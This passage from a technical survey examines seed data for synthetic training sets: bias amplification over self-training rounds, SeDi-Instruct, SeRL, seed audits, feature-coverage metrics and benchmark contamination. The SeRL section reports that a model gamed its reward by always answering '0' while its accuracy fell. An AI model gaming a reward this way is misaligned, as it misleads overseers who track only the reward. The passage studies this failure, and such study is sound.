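| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 12.57 | 42.0 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 11.31 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 12.44 | 35.5 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 12.57 | 33.8 | 26.9 | 34.6 |
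| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | – | 32.1 | 24.6 | – |

With openings, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. With demonstrations, it peaked at 18.82 in the second round and then returned to 13.45. This doesn't look like a recovery, because by the last round the model trained with demonstrations scored at chance on MMLU, and its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. These figures are also averages, and professions differed widely. With demonstrations, accuracy for male nurses started 9 points below accuracy for female nurses and ended 29 points below, while the gap for attorneys shrank from 20.5 points to almost nothing. With openings, the gap for nurses reached 43 points.

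In the first round with openings, the gap grew by 2.7 points while MMLU scores barely changed, which supports the researchers' conclusion that bias rises before quality falls. In the control, where the model trained only on human biographies, the gap stayed between 11 and 13. This strengthens the case that generated text caused the increase.

The evidence that quality held up is weaker. As one sign, the researchers cite a drop in perplexity from 16.1 to 10.6 with openings. But they computed it on each round's own training data, and a model's output is usually easier to predict than human writing, so the drop may mean only that the text became more uniform. In one example, the original biography described a dietitian who had studied in Italy, taught Pilates and had four children. In later rounds, the model replaced these details with generic clinical experience and scraps of web pages such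 as "Read more". Perplexity on unseen human biographies would have been a better measure.

MMLU scores also fell substantially, and by round 3 the loss was obvious with both openings and demonstrations as seeds. Scores fell almost as much in the control as with openings, so much of that decline probably came from repeatedly training a small model on biographies alone. Only the version with demonstrations scored clearly lower than the control.

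Not every measure of bias rose steadily. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotypical sentences with slightly altered versions, the model with openings preferred the stereotypical sentence 57.8% of the time at the start, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five. Another measure, SoFA, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 with openings, but with demonstrations it rose to 0.79 and then fell to 0.71.

A second experiment restarted training from an earlier version of the model in each round, using the latest model only to write the data. This protected general knowledge better, with final MMLU scores of 39.1 for openings and 37.3 for demonstrations. The gap still ended at 17.9 for openings and 18.9 for demonstrations, so restarting from a clean model didn't remove the bias already in the data. With demonstrations, the gap stayed high while the model remained competent, which is another reason to distrust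 the apparent recovery in the first experiment.

These results come from one small model and one kind of text, and the scores vary enough that the exact timing is uncertain. The most useful finding for developers is that including human text in every prompt didn't keep the gap small. If the generator trains on its own output, developers also need to keep human examples in the training data and measure bias separately from quality.

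### Replacing seeds during training

*SeDi-Instruct* changes its seeds while a model is training, whereas most pipelines choose theirs beforehand. It starts with the Self-Instruct seeds and shows three at a time to GPT-3.5, which writes new instructions. Llama 3 8B trains on the results, and the method uses a log of that training to choose which generated instructions become seeds.

The log records the gradient norm of each batch of 16 instructions, which measures how strongly the batch pushes the model to change. After the first ten training steps, the pipeline picks the batch with the highest norm out of every ten batches. Instructions in that batch can join the seed pool if their wording differs enough from the existing seeds.

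The pipeline removes seeds with low scores because they tend to produce repetitive instructions. A seed's score is the share of instructions generated from it that passed the overlap filter. For example, if 21 of 25 instructions have passed, the score is 0.84. If a prompt containing that seed then produces five more instructions and four pass, the score falls to 25/30, or 0.83. Each prompt's results count toward the scores of all three seeds in it, so a good seed's score can fall because of the other two.

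The looser overlap limit described earlier would let more repetition into the data. To compensate, the pipeline sorts instructions into 16 groups by similarity and takes one from each group for every batch. This keeps each batch varied but can't add a kind of request that the whole dataset lacks.

Three things limit drift. The similarity check keeps near-copies from filling the seed pool, the scores remove seeds that produce repetition, and GPT-3.5 is never trained on the output, so feedback runs only through the pool. But no rule reserves a place for human seeds, and as generated seeds replace them, *a* in the toy model can fall towards zero. A high gradient norm, like the high loss that Du and colleagues used to select difficult seeds, may come from a wrong or garbled answer as well as from a useful one. Because the seed scores depend on wording, a seed that passes on a consistent prejudice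 in varied language would also score well.

The trained model scored only slightly higher than ordinary Self-Instruct, averaging 46.9 on four benchmarks compared with 46.1. The claimed improvement of 5.2% matches the average of the four relative gains, and most of it comes from a rise on AlpacaEval from 4.6 to 5.4. The reduction in requests to the generator was clearer, with 36% fewer needed to produce 10,000 accepted instructions.

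*SeDi-Instruct* also includes a test, presented as an investigation of model collapse, that replaced GPT-3.5 with the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct as the generator. The average fell by about 1.5 points, compared with 2.9 for Self-Instruct. The method therefore tolerates a weaker generator to some extent, but the test provides little evidence about collapse because the generator wasn't trained on its own output over several rounds. The method also gives no special protection to safety data. In the paper's examples, the trained model answered harmful requests, although a cautionary system prompt helped.

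### Filtering problems that a model writes for itself

In *SeRL*, one model writes problems, answers them and learns from the answers. The researchers started with 500 human-written mathematics problems and trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning. A quarter of the demonstrations came from the human problems and the rest from generated ones, which reverses Self-Instruct's proportions. The aim was for the problems to get harder as the model improved.

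The new problems come without correct answers, so the model answers each one 16 times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. The pipeline filters problems for overlap, unsuitable words and length, much as Self-Instruct does. It also keeps only problems on which 20% to 80% of the answers match the most common one. Below that range, the most common answer is unreliable, and above it the model has little left to learn from the problem.

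This last filter was essential. With all the filters, Llama scored 52.6 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after three rounds, compared with 11.6 without the difficulty filter. Without that filter, the model learned to earn the reward by always giving the same answer, ending its solutions with "0" even after working out something else. Its average reward kept rising as its accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the problem.

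| Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SeRL*, majority vote | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| Model scores its own answers | 47.6 | 42.4 | 38.3 | 32.7 |

The comparison in the lower row adapts Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method to mathematics. Llama's scores for its own answers had little relation to whether they were correct, and its performance fell in every round. Majority votes were a much better indicator of correctness. The larger Qwen model was also a better judge, and its results declined far less. The method for choosing which answers to reward can therefore greatly affect a loop's stability, even with the same seeds.

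Llama's score stayed between 52.0 and 52.7 over three more rounds of *SeRL*. The paper attributes the plateau to the limits of the model's underlying ability, because training mainly taught it to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by majority vote over several attempts.

Problem length changed mostly in the first round. The human seeds averaged 78 tokens with a standard deviation of 106, while the first generated set averaged 57 with a standard deviation of 27. The next two sets were similar, averaging 60 and 59. The length filter, which removed problems of more than 150 words, probably caused some of the initial narrowing. The lack of further narrowing is encouraging, but length and benchmark scores can't show whether particular kinds of problem disappeared. The researchers warn that loops like this may amplify biases in the seeds.

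Majority voting would be risky for value data because it can amplify a model's existing preferences, as a judge without outside guidance can. Agreement between answers is useful evidence of correctness in mathematics, but on a moral question it may only reflect the opinion the model already favoured. The difficulty filter wouldn't prevent this amplification, since it would keep a contested moral question on which 60% of the answers agree.

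## Auditing a seed set and what grew from it

An audit compares the seeds and the finished dataset with the data the developer wanted. If coding tasks make up 5% of the seeds and 10% of the finished dataset, expansion has doubled their share. That is a fault only if the developer wanted a share other than 10%, so the audit has to begin with a target.

### Stating the target and labelling the data

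The target is a short description of who will use the model, in which languages, what they will ask about and roughly how often. If a log of real requests exists, it can supply the proportions. A developer may choose different proportions, for example by making questions about overdoses more common than they are in real use, because bad answers to those do more harm. It helps to write the target before looking at the output, since almost any mix can seem reasonable afterwards.

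The developer then labels every seed by task, topic, stance, format, language and the groups of people it mentions. For the question about hiding a mother's pills in her food, the task is giving advice, the topic is dementia care, and the person mentioned is an older woman with an illness. The stance is the answer's recommendation to talk to a pharmacist first. One person can label a few hundred seeds by hand in a day or two.

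A model can do part of the audit. In *CodecLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had a strong model label each seed with one use case and up to three skills, such as "creative writing" with "role-play" and "sports". These labels describe what a task demands but not its stance or the people in it, so data about values need further labels.

The developer labels a random sample of the output in the same way as the seeds. The safest method is to have the same people label both, with seeds and outputs shuffled together and their origin hidden, so that they apply the same standard. If two people label some of the same items, the developer can also see how often they disagree.

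The seeds are a complete count, so only the output share has a sampling error. If a share q of n sampled outputs has a label, the 95% margin is about

1.96 √[q(1 − q)/n]

Suppose carers appear in 4 of 200 seeds (2%) and 20 of 400 sampled outputs (5%). The margin of error is 2.1 percentage points, so the share in the whole dataset is probably between 2.9% and 7.1%, or 1.4 to 3.6 times the share in the seeds. This margin covers only sampling error, and running the pipeline again could give a different share.

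A label missing from the sample may still occur in the dataset. If none of 400 sampled items concerns carers, such items could still make up as much as 3/400 (0.75%) of the dataset, or 375 items in 50,000. This is the same arithmetic as for the chance of a random seed set missing a rare kind. Searching the whole dataset for words such as "dementia" is an easier way to check than labelling thousands more items.

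### Classification tasks in Self-Instruct

Wang and colleagues published counts of classification tasks for both the seeds and the output of Self-Instruct, so the comparison can be tried on real numbers.

| | Classification tasks | Other tasks | Classification share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 25 | 150 | 14.3% |
| Generated instructions | 11,584 | 40,861 | 22.1% |

The share grew by a factor of about 1.5. Both rows are complete counts, so sampling error can't explain the difference, but a change of labeller might. People labelled the seeds, and GPT-3 labelled the output. If p is the true share of classification tasks, m the fraction of them that GPT-3 misses, and f the fraction of other tasks that it wrongly calls classification, then

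observed share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If p is still 14.3% and m is zero, an f of 9.1% is enough to produce the observed 22.1%. GPT-3 could have created the whole increase by mislabelling one in eleven ordinary tasks.

The labelling prompt may have caused some errors of this kind. According to the paper's description, it contained 12 classification tasks and 19 others, but the printed prompt has 7 and 12. Either way, more than a third of the examples had the answer "yes", compared with a seventh of the seeds, which may have made GPT-3 answer "yes" too often. The boundary between classification and other tasks was also vague. One "yes" example asks for the oldest person in a list, although the possible answers change with every list.

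If the labels are right, the generator probably favoured classification tasks. A quarter of the demonstrations came from earlier output, so once the output had reached its final mix, about 16.2% of demonstrations were classification tasks. In the toy model of feedback, a gain of 1.36 turns that 16.2% into the output's 22.1%. The same gain without any reuse of generated tasks would have given 19.4%, so reuse would account for about a third of the increase. The overlap filter probably lowered the share of classification tasks, because their instructions often share stock phrases such as "classify the sentiment of".

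A hand-labelled sample would distinguish between these explanations. With 400 instructions, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, small enough to tell 22% from 14%. Labelling the 200 instructions in Wang and colleagues' quality check would have given a margin of about six points.

The audit should also count the items the model trains on. Self-Instruct averages 1.6 instances per instruction. Classification tasks may have more, with one for each possible label, and so may make up more than 22% of the training data. The paper doesn't break down instances by type.

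### Tracing outputs to their nearest seeds

Individual seeds can have far too much influence even when the shares match. To check for this, the developer finds the most similar seed for each output and records the similarity score. Outputs with very high scores are near-copies. If one seed out of 200 is the closest match for a tenth of the outputs, it is worth reading closely.

Wang and colleagues plotted the ROUGE-L score between each generated instruction and its nearest seed, and concluded that many instructions overlapped little with the seeds. But the overlap filter had already removed any instruction that scored 0.7 or more against a seed, so GPT-3 may have written many close copies that the plot leaves out. Scoring the raw output as well as the filtered output would show how much the generator copies.

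Roy and colleagues gave three small open models the same 175 seeds that GPT-3 had received, then compared the resulting instructions with GPT-3's. On average, an instruction had a similarity score of about 0.62 with its nearest match in the GPT-3 set. They take this as evidence that small models can write good instructions. The resemblance could also come from the shared seeds, or from the size of the GPT-3 set, since 52,445 instructions offer far more chances of a close match than 175 seeds do. A second batch from the same models with different seeds would show how much of the similarity the seeds caused.

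An audit should repeat the search with embeddings to catch paraphrases. A developer can also avoid some of the guesswork by recording which seeds were in the prompt for each generated item, although the record won't show which of them influenced the item.

### Removing or swapping seeds

Similarity to a seed doesn't prove that the seed caused anything. For a more direct test, the developer can remove the suspect seed, or replace it with one that differs in a single respect, and regenerate a few hundred items with everything else unchanged. If one seed about a rude customer seems to have filled the dataset with angry people, the developer can make the customer polite and count the angry people again. If the generator may also be responsible, the crossed test covers both.

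Changing the prompt's instructions is no substitute for changing the seeds. Recasens and colleagues first told their generators to mirror the patterns in the examples, which could have explained why skewed examples gave skewed data. They then dropped that instruction and asked two models for realistic criminal-justice records, with the same 80 examples in the prompt, and the bias still passed into the output.

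*CodecLM* includes something close to a seed swap. One of its comparison methods, WizardLM, makes existing instructions more complex. The researchers ran it once with seeds from the Alpaca dataset and once with seeds that Gemini Pro had written to match labels from the test benchmarks. They trained two sizes of Llama on 2,000 items from each run. The Gemini Pro seeds gave higher scores on all four benchmarks at both sizes, by 0.8 to 7.5 points. Their closer match to the benchmarks probably helped, but the comparison also changed which model wrote the seeds.

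*CodecLM* reports a cleaner removal test, in which the researchers kept a random part of the labels and generated more items per label to keep the dataset the same size. Performance rose with the share of labels kept, but keeping 60% gave nearly the full result. Removing seeds at random therefore shows little about rare ones, because a benchmark average may hardly change when a few uncommon kinds of request disappear. To measure the effect of rare seeds, the developer has to remove seeds of one kind and then test on that kind.

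### Feature Activation Coverage

People can only label the kinds of request they have thought of. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the missing kinds in a language model's internal activity. A feature is a recurring pattern in that activity, and the paper's measure, Feature Activation Coverage, is the share of wanted features that a dataset activates.

To find the features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This activity is a list of 4,096 numbers for each word or piece of a word. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the list from 65,536 features, of which only 20 can be active at once. This limit makes each feature more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. One feature responded to questions about whom to rob, another to requests for help with cheating in exams, and a third just to the word "According".

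The method then works in four steps.

1. GPT-4o mini reads the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly, summarises them, and rates how relevant the feature is to the task.
2. The researchers run a large reference corpus through the model and list the relevant features that become active at least once. These are the wanted features, F_ref.
3. They do the same for the dataset under examination, which gives F_data. Coverage is |F_data| / |F_ref|, and the missing set consists of the features in F_ref that are not in F_data.
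4. For each missing feature, a generator writes a few candidate items from the summary. The item that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly become demonstrations for a second prompt. The pipeline keeps only the new items that activate the feature enough.

Taken literally, the ratio also counts relevant features that appear in the dataset but not in the reference corpus, so an audit should count only features found in both. The paper's percentages seem to have a narrower meaning. For toxicity, the reported coverage of 81.78% matches 175 of the 214 features missing from the starting data, so it apparently measures the share of missing features that the new items supplied, not the share of all relevant features covered.

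The second prompt in step 4 affects how many gaps the generator fills. With a single prompt and no demonstrations, it filled 69.6% of the gaps for toxicity. The demonstrations in this method are also seeds, but a model wrote them and the autoencoder selected them.

Li, Wu and colleagues compared the resulting data with equal amounts from seven other generation methods. The table's last column gives the correlation between coverage and performance.

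| Task and measure | Baseline | Best other method | Targeted data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests (area under precision-recall curve) | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 0.95 |
| Reward model (accuracy at picking the preferred answer) | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 0.85 |
| Steering flattery (control score) | 16.7 | 21.3 | 40.7 | 0.88 |
| Steering survival instinct (control score) | −2.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 0.79 |
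| Following instructions (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.8 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 0.72 |

The steering scores measure how much a behaviour changes when researchers push the model's internal activity towards it rather than away from it. These results are the least reliable, because the pipeline kept only three items for this task and the baseline score for flattery varied by 38 points between runs. The lead in toxicity detection is also less certain than it looks, since the best two methods differ by 3.8 points and each varied by about four points.

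The correlation of 0.95 applies only to toxicity and seems to be based on roughly one dataset per generation method, including one that the researchers built to raise coverage. They ran a better test by varying how many gaps they filled. In a simpler training set-up, filling 30% of the gaps gave a toxicity score of 45.6, and filling all of them gave 49.1. The score also rose with coverage when they kept the total at 200 items, so the gain didn't come only from having more data.

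For instruction following, training on 2,000 targeted items gave a win rate comparable to *Magpie*'s with 300,000. The researchers took the *Magpie* figure from its paper without repeating the training, so differences in training procedure could account for part of the result. When they generated *Magpie* data themselves and trained on an equal number of items, the resulting model won only 6.7% of comparisons.

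### The reference corpus and the choice of features

Coverage only reveals gaps relative to the reference corpus. The corpus here came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with human preferences, and a similar dataset, HelpSteer2. For toxicity, it was a sample of 8,637 HH-RLHF items. If nobody in the corpus asks about caring for a parent, no feature for such questions will count as wanted, and a dataset without those questions can still score 100%. A developer therefore has to choose a corpus that matches the written target, and may need to collect requests from the groups most likely to be absent.

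A high score also doesn't mean there are enough items of each kind, because a single item is enough to cover a feature. Weighting features by how often or how strongly they were active changed the toxicity score by less than a point, but this was an average over the whole test and doesn't show that one item about dementia can teach a model to answer carers well.

A second limit is that the audit relies on GPT-4o mini to choose the relevant features. Two people checked a sample of the features it selected and agreed that 84–86% were relevant, depending on the task. They looked only at selected features, so the check doesn't measure how many relevant features GPT-4o mini rejected. Rejecting a relevant feature is the more serious error in an audit, because a rejected feature can never appear in the missing set.

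Li, Wu and colleagues also flipped 20% of the relevance labels at random, which lowered the toxicity score from 62.6 to 59.7. Targeting randomly chosen features gave a score of only 50.6, so the choice of features clearly matters. The small drop from flipped labels suggests that the method tolerates scattered mistakes, but a model that consistently overlooks one subject would concentrate its errors in that subject.

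The list of gaps also depends on the model. Llama, Mistral and Qwen had different numbers of missing features for the same task, and Qwen learned more from gaps found with Llama's features than from gaps found with its own. A second search after training found another 113 missing features, and filling some of them raised the toxicity score from 61.1 to 64.2. Auditors who use this method should report the model, layer, corpus and threshold along with the score. They should also treat the missing features as places to look, because a person still has to decide whether each gap matters.

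### Checking overlap with test sets

If seeds resemble the test questions, a good test result may be weak evidence of how the model handles other requests. Wang and colleagues matched each Self-Instruct seed with the most similar test instruction. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.21 for the research benchmark and 0.34 for 252 user-oriented instructions that some of the authors had written. One instruction, "answer the following question", appeared in both the seeds and the user-oriented test, but with different questions.

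One would expect the higher figure when the same group writes both the seeds and the test. Length can also affect the scores. A ten-word instruction that appears whole inside a forty-word one scores only 0.4, so a low average doesn't rule out shared content. These figures also leave out the 52,445 generated instructions, any of which could match a test item even if no seed does.

*CodecLM* deliberately took its seeds from 20% of each test benchmark and reported results on the whole benchmark, including that 20%. To justify this, the researchers report that leaving those items out hardly changed the gap between methods and that no generated instruction overlapped with them. The first reason is stronger. The generator saw only labels for the seeds' use case and skills, not their wording, so a comparison of texts could easily miss what it had learned from them. The results show how the method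 performs when a developer knows the test's mix of tasks in advance, and they may be too favourable for a model whose users ask for something else.

Drawing separate seed and evaluation items from one source is a milder version of the same problem. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) takes its validation and test sets from the same datasets as its seeds. This common practice doesn't put test answers into the training data, but, as with *Unnatural Instructions*, it can hide a dependence on one format.

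Test questions can also enter through other people's datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that a mathematics dataset called Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the questions in the Omni-MATH benchmark. Its developers hadn't added the benchmark themselves, but they had used two datasets that already included 79% and 58% of it. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the same laboratory, warns that developers often choose such datasets as high-quality seeds, which spreads the test questions further. Developers should check seeds and outputs separately against every test set, and find out what the source datasets contain.

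### The same seeds in many datasets

Researchers have reused the 175 Self-Instruct tasks for years. Stanford's Alpaca used them with a stronger generator in 2023, and Roy and colleagues used them again in 2025. Alpaca's output became the starting point for Evol-Instruct and for the rewritten instructions in Global Eye. *CodecLM* used a random part of Alpaca as seeds for competing methods, including Self-Instruct itself. *CodecLM*'s own seeds included a fifth of the 252 test instructions from the Self-Instruct project.

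If the 175 tasks have a gap or a quirk, all of these datasets may share it. Combining several of them then won't dilute it as a developer might expect if they think of the datasets as independent sources. Agreement between models trained on them is also weaker evidence than it seems.

Li, Shang and colleagues mapped such connections on a larger scale. Their system of language-model agents started with 83 widely used datasets, read documentation, papers and blogs, and recorded each dataset's sources with supporting evidence. It then traced the sources of those sources, producing a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. People reviewed the system's low-confidence links.

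One of these datasets, open-instruct-v1, includes the Self-Instruct data by more than one route, so 46% of its items are redundant. Only exact matches of instruction, input and output count as redundant here, which excludes paraphrases and new tasks derived from the same seeds. Of the 83 starting datasets, 17 had more than 1% redundancy of this kind. The number of new independent sources of general-purpose data in the graph also fell, from 41 released in 2024 to five in 2025.

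To show a use for the graph, Li, Shang and colleagues sampled 570,000 instructions only from datasets with no known ancestors. The sample had a Vendi score, which measures diversity, of 452, compared with 438 for OpenHermes-2.5, which is slightly larger, and 133 for a dataset twice the size. They did not measure the performance of a model trained on the sample.

The graph can't include a source that developers never mentioned. A model, rather than a person, may also have written the seeds. *DroidCall* (2024), a dataset for controlling Android phones, had a model write its seeds by imitating existing datasets, to save the work of writing them by hand. It then expanded those seeds with the Self-Instruct method. An audit that stopped at the seeds would miss the older datasets that shaped them.

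### Recording the findings

Published audits of seed composition seem to be rare, and no documentation standard for seeds appears to be in common use. *OpenDataArena* notes that information about a dataset's origins is usually scattered across papers, repositories and blogs, and is rarely in a standard form. One exception is *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project for Portuguese language models. It lists the 15 datasets that supplied its seeds and gives statistics for each generator and each seed dataset. It also searches the synthetic text for sequences of words or word pieces that appear in its benchmarks.

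For alignment data, a useful record would contain at least the following.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Who wrote or selected each seed, and any dataset or model it came from | Finding shared ancestors and machine-written seeds |
| The target, the labels and the instructions for labellers | Repeating the comparison of shares |
| Complete prompts, generator version and settings | Regenerating a batch with one seed changed |
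| The demonstrations behind each output | Tracing outputs without relying on similarity |
| Rejected items and the filter that removed them | Separating the filter's effect from the generator's |
| Test sets checked, and the method used | Judging how far to trust the results |
| Known gaps that remain | Warning people who reuse the data as seeds |

Records for individual items can also hold quality scores, but these need testing. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of synthetic data for African languages, used automatic checks to score each candidate for quality, label correctness, leakage and reliance on shortcuts. Several selection methods then chose training examples from the same pool of candidates, so differences between generation runs couldn't affect the comparison. Better audit scores did not reliably mean more useful training data. Before rejecting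 a seed set because of a score, a developer can train a small model with and without the suspect items and compare the results on the kinds of request named in the target.
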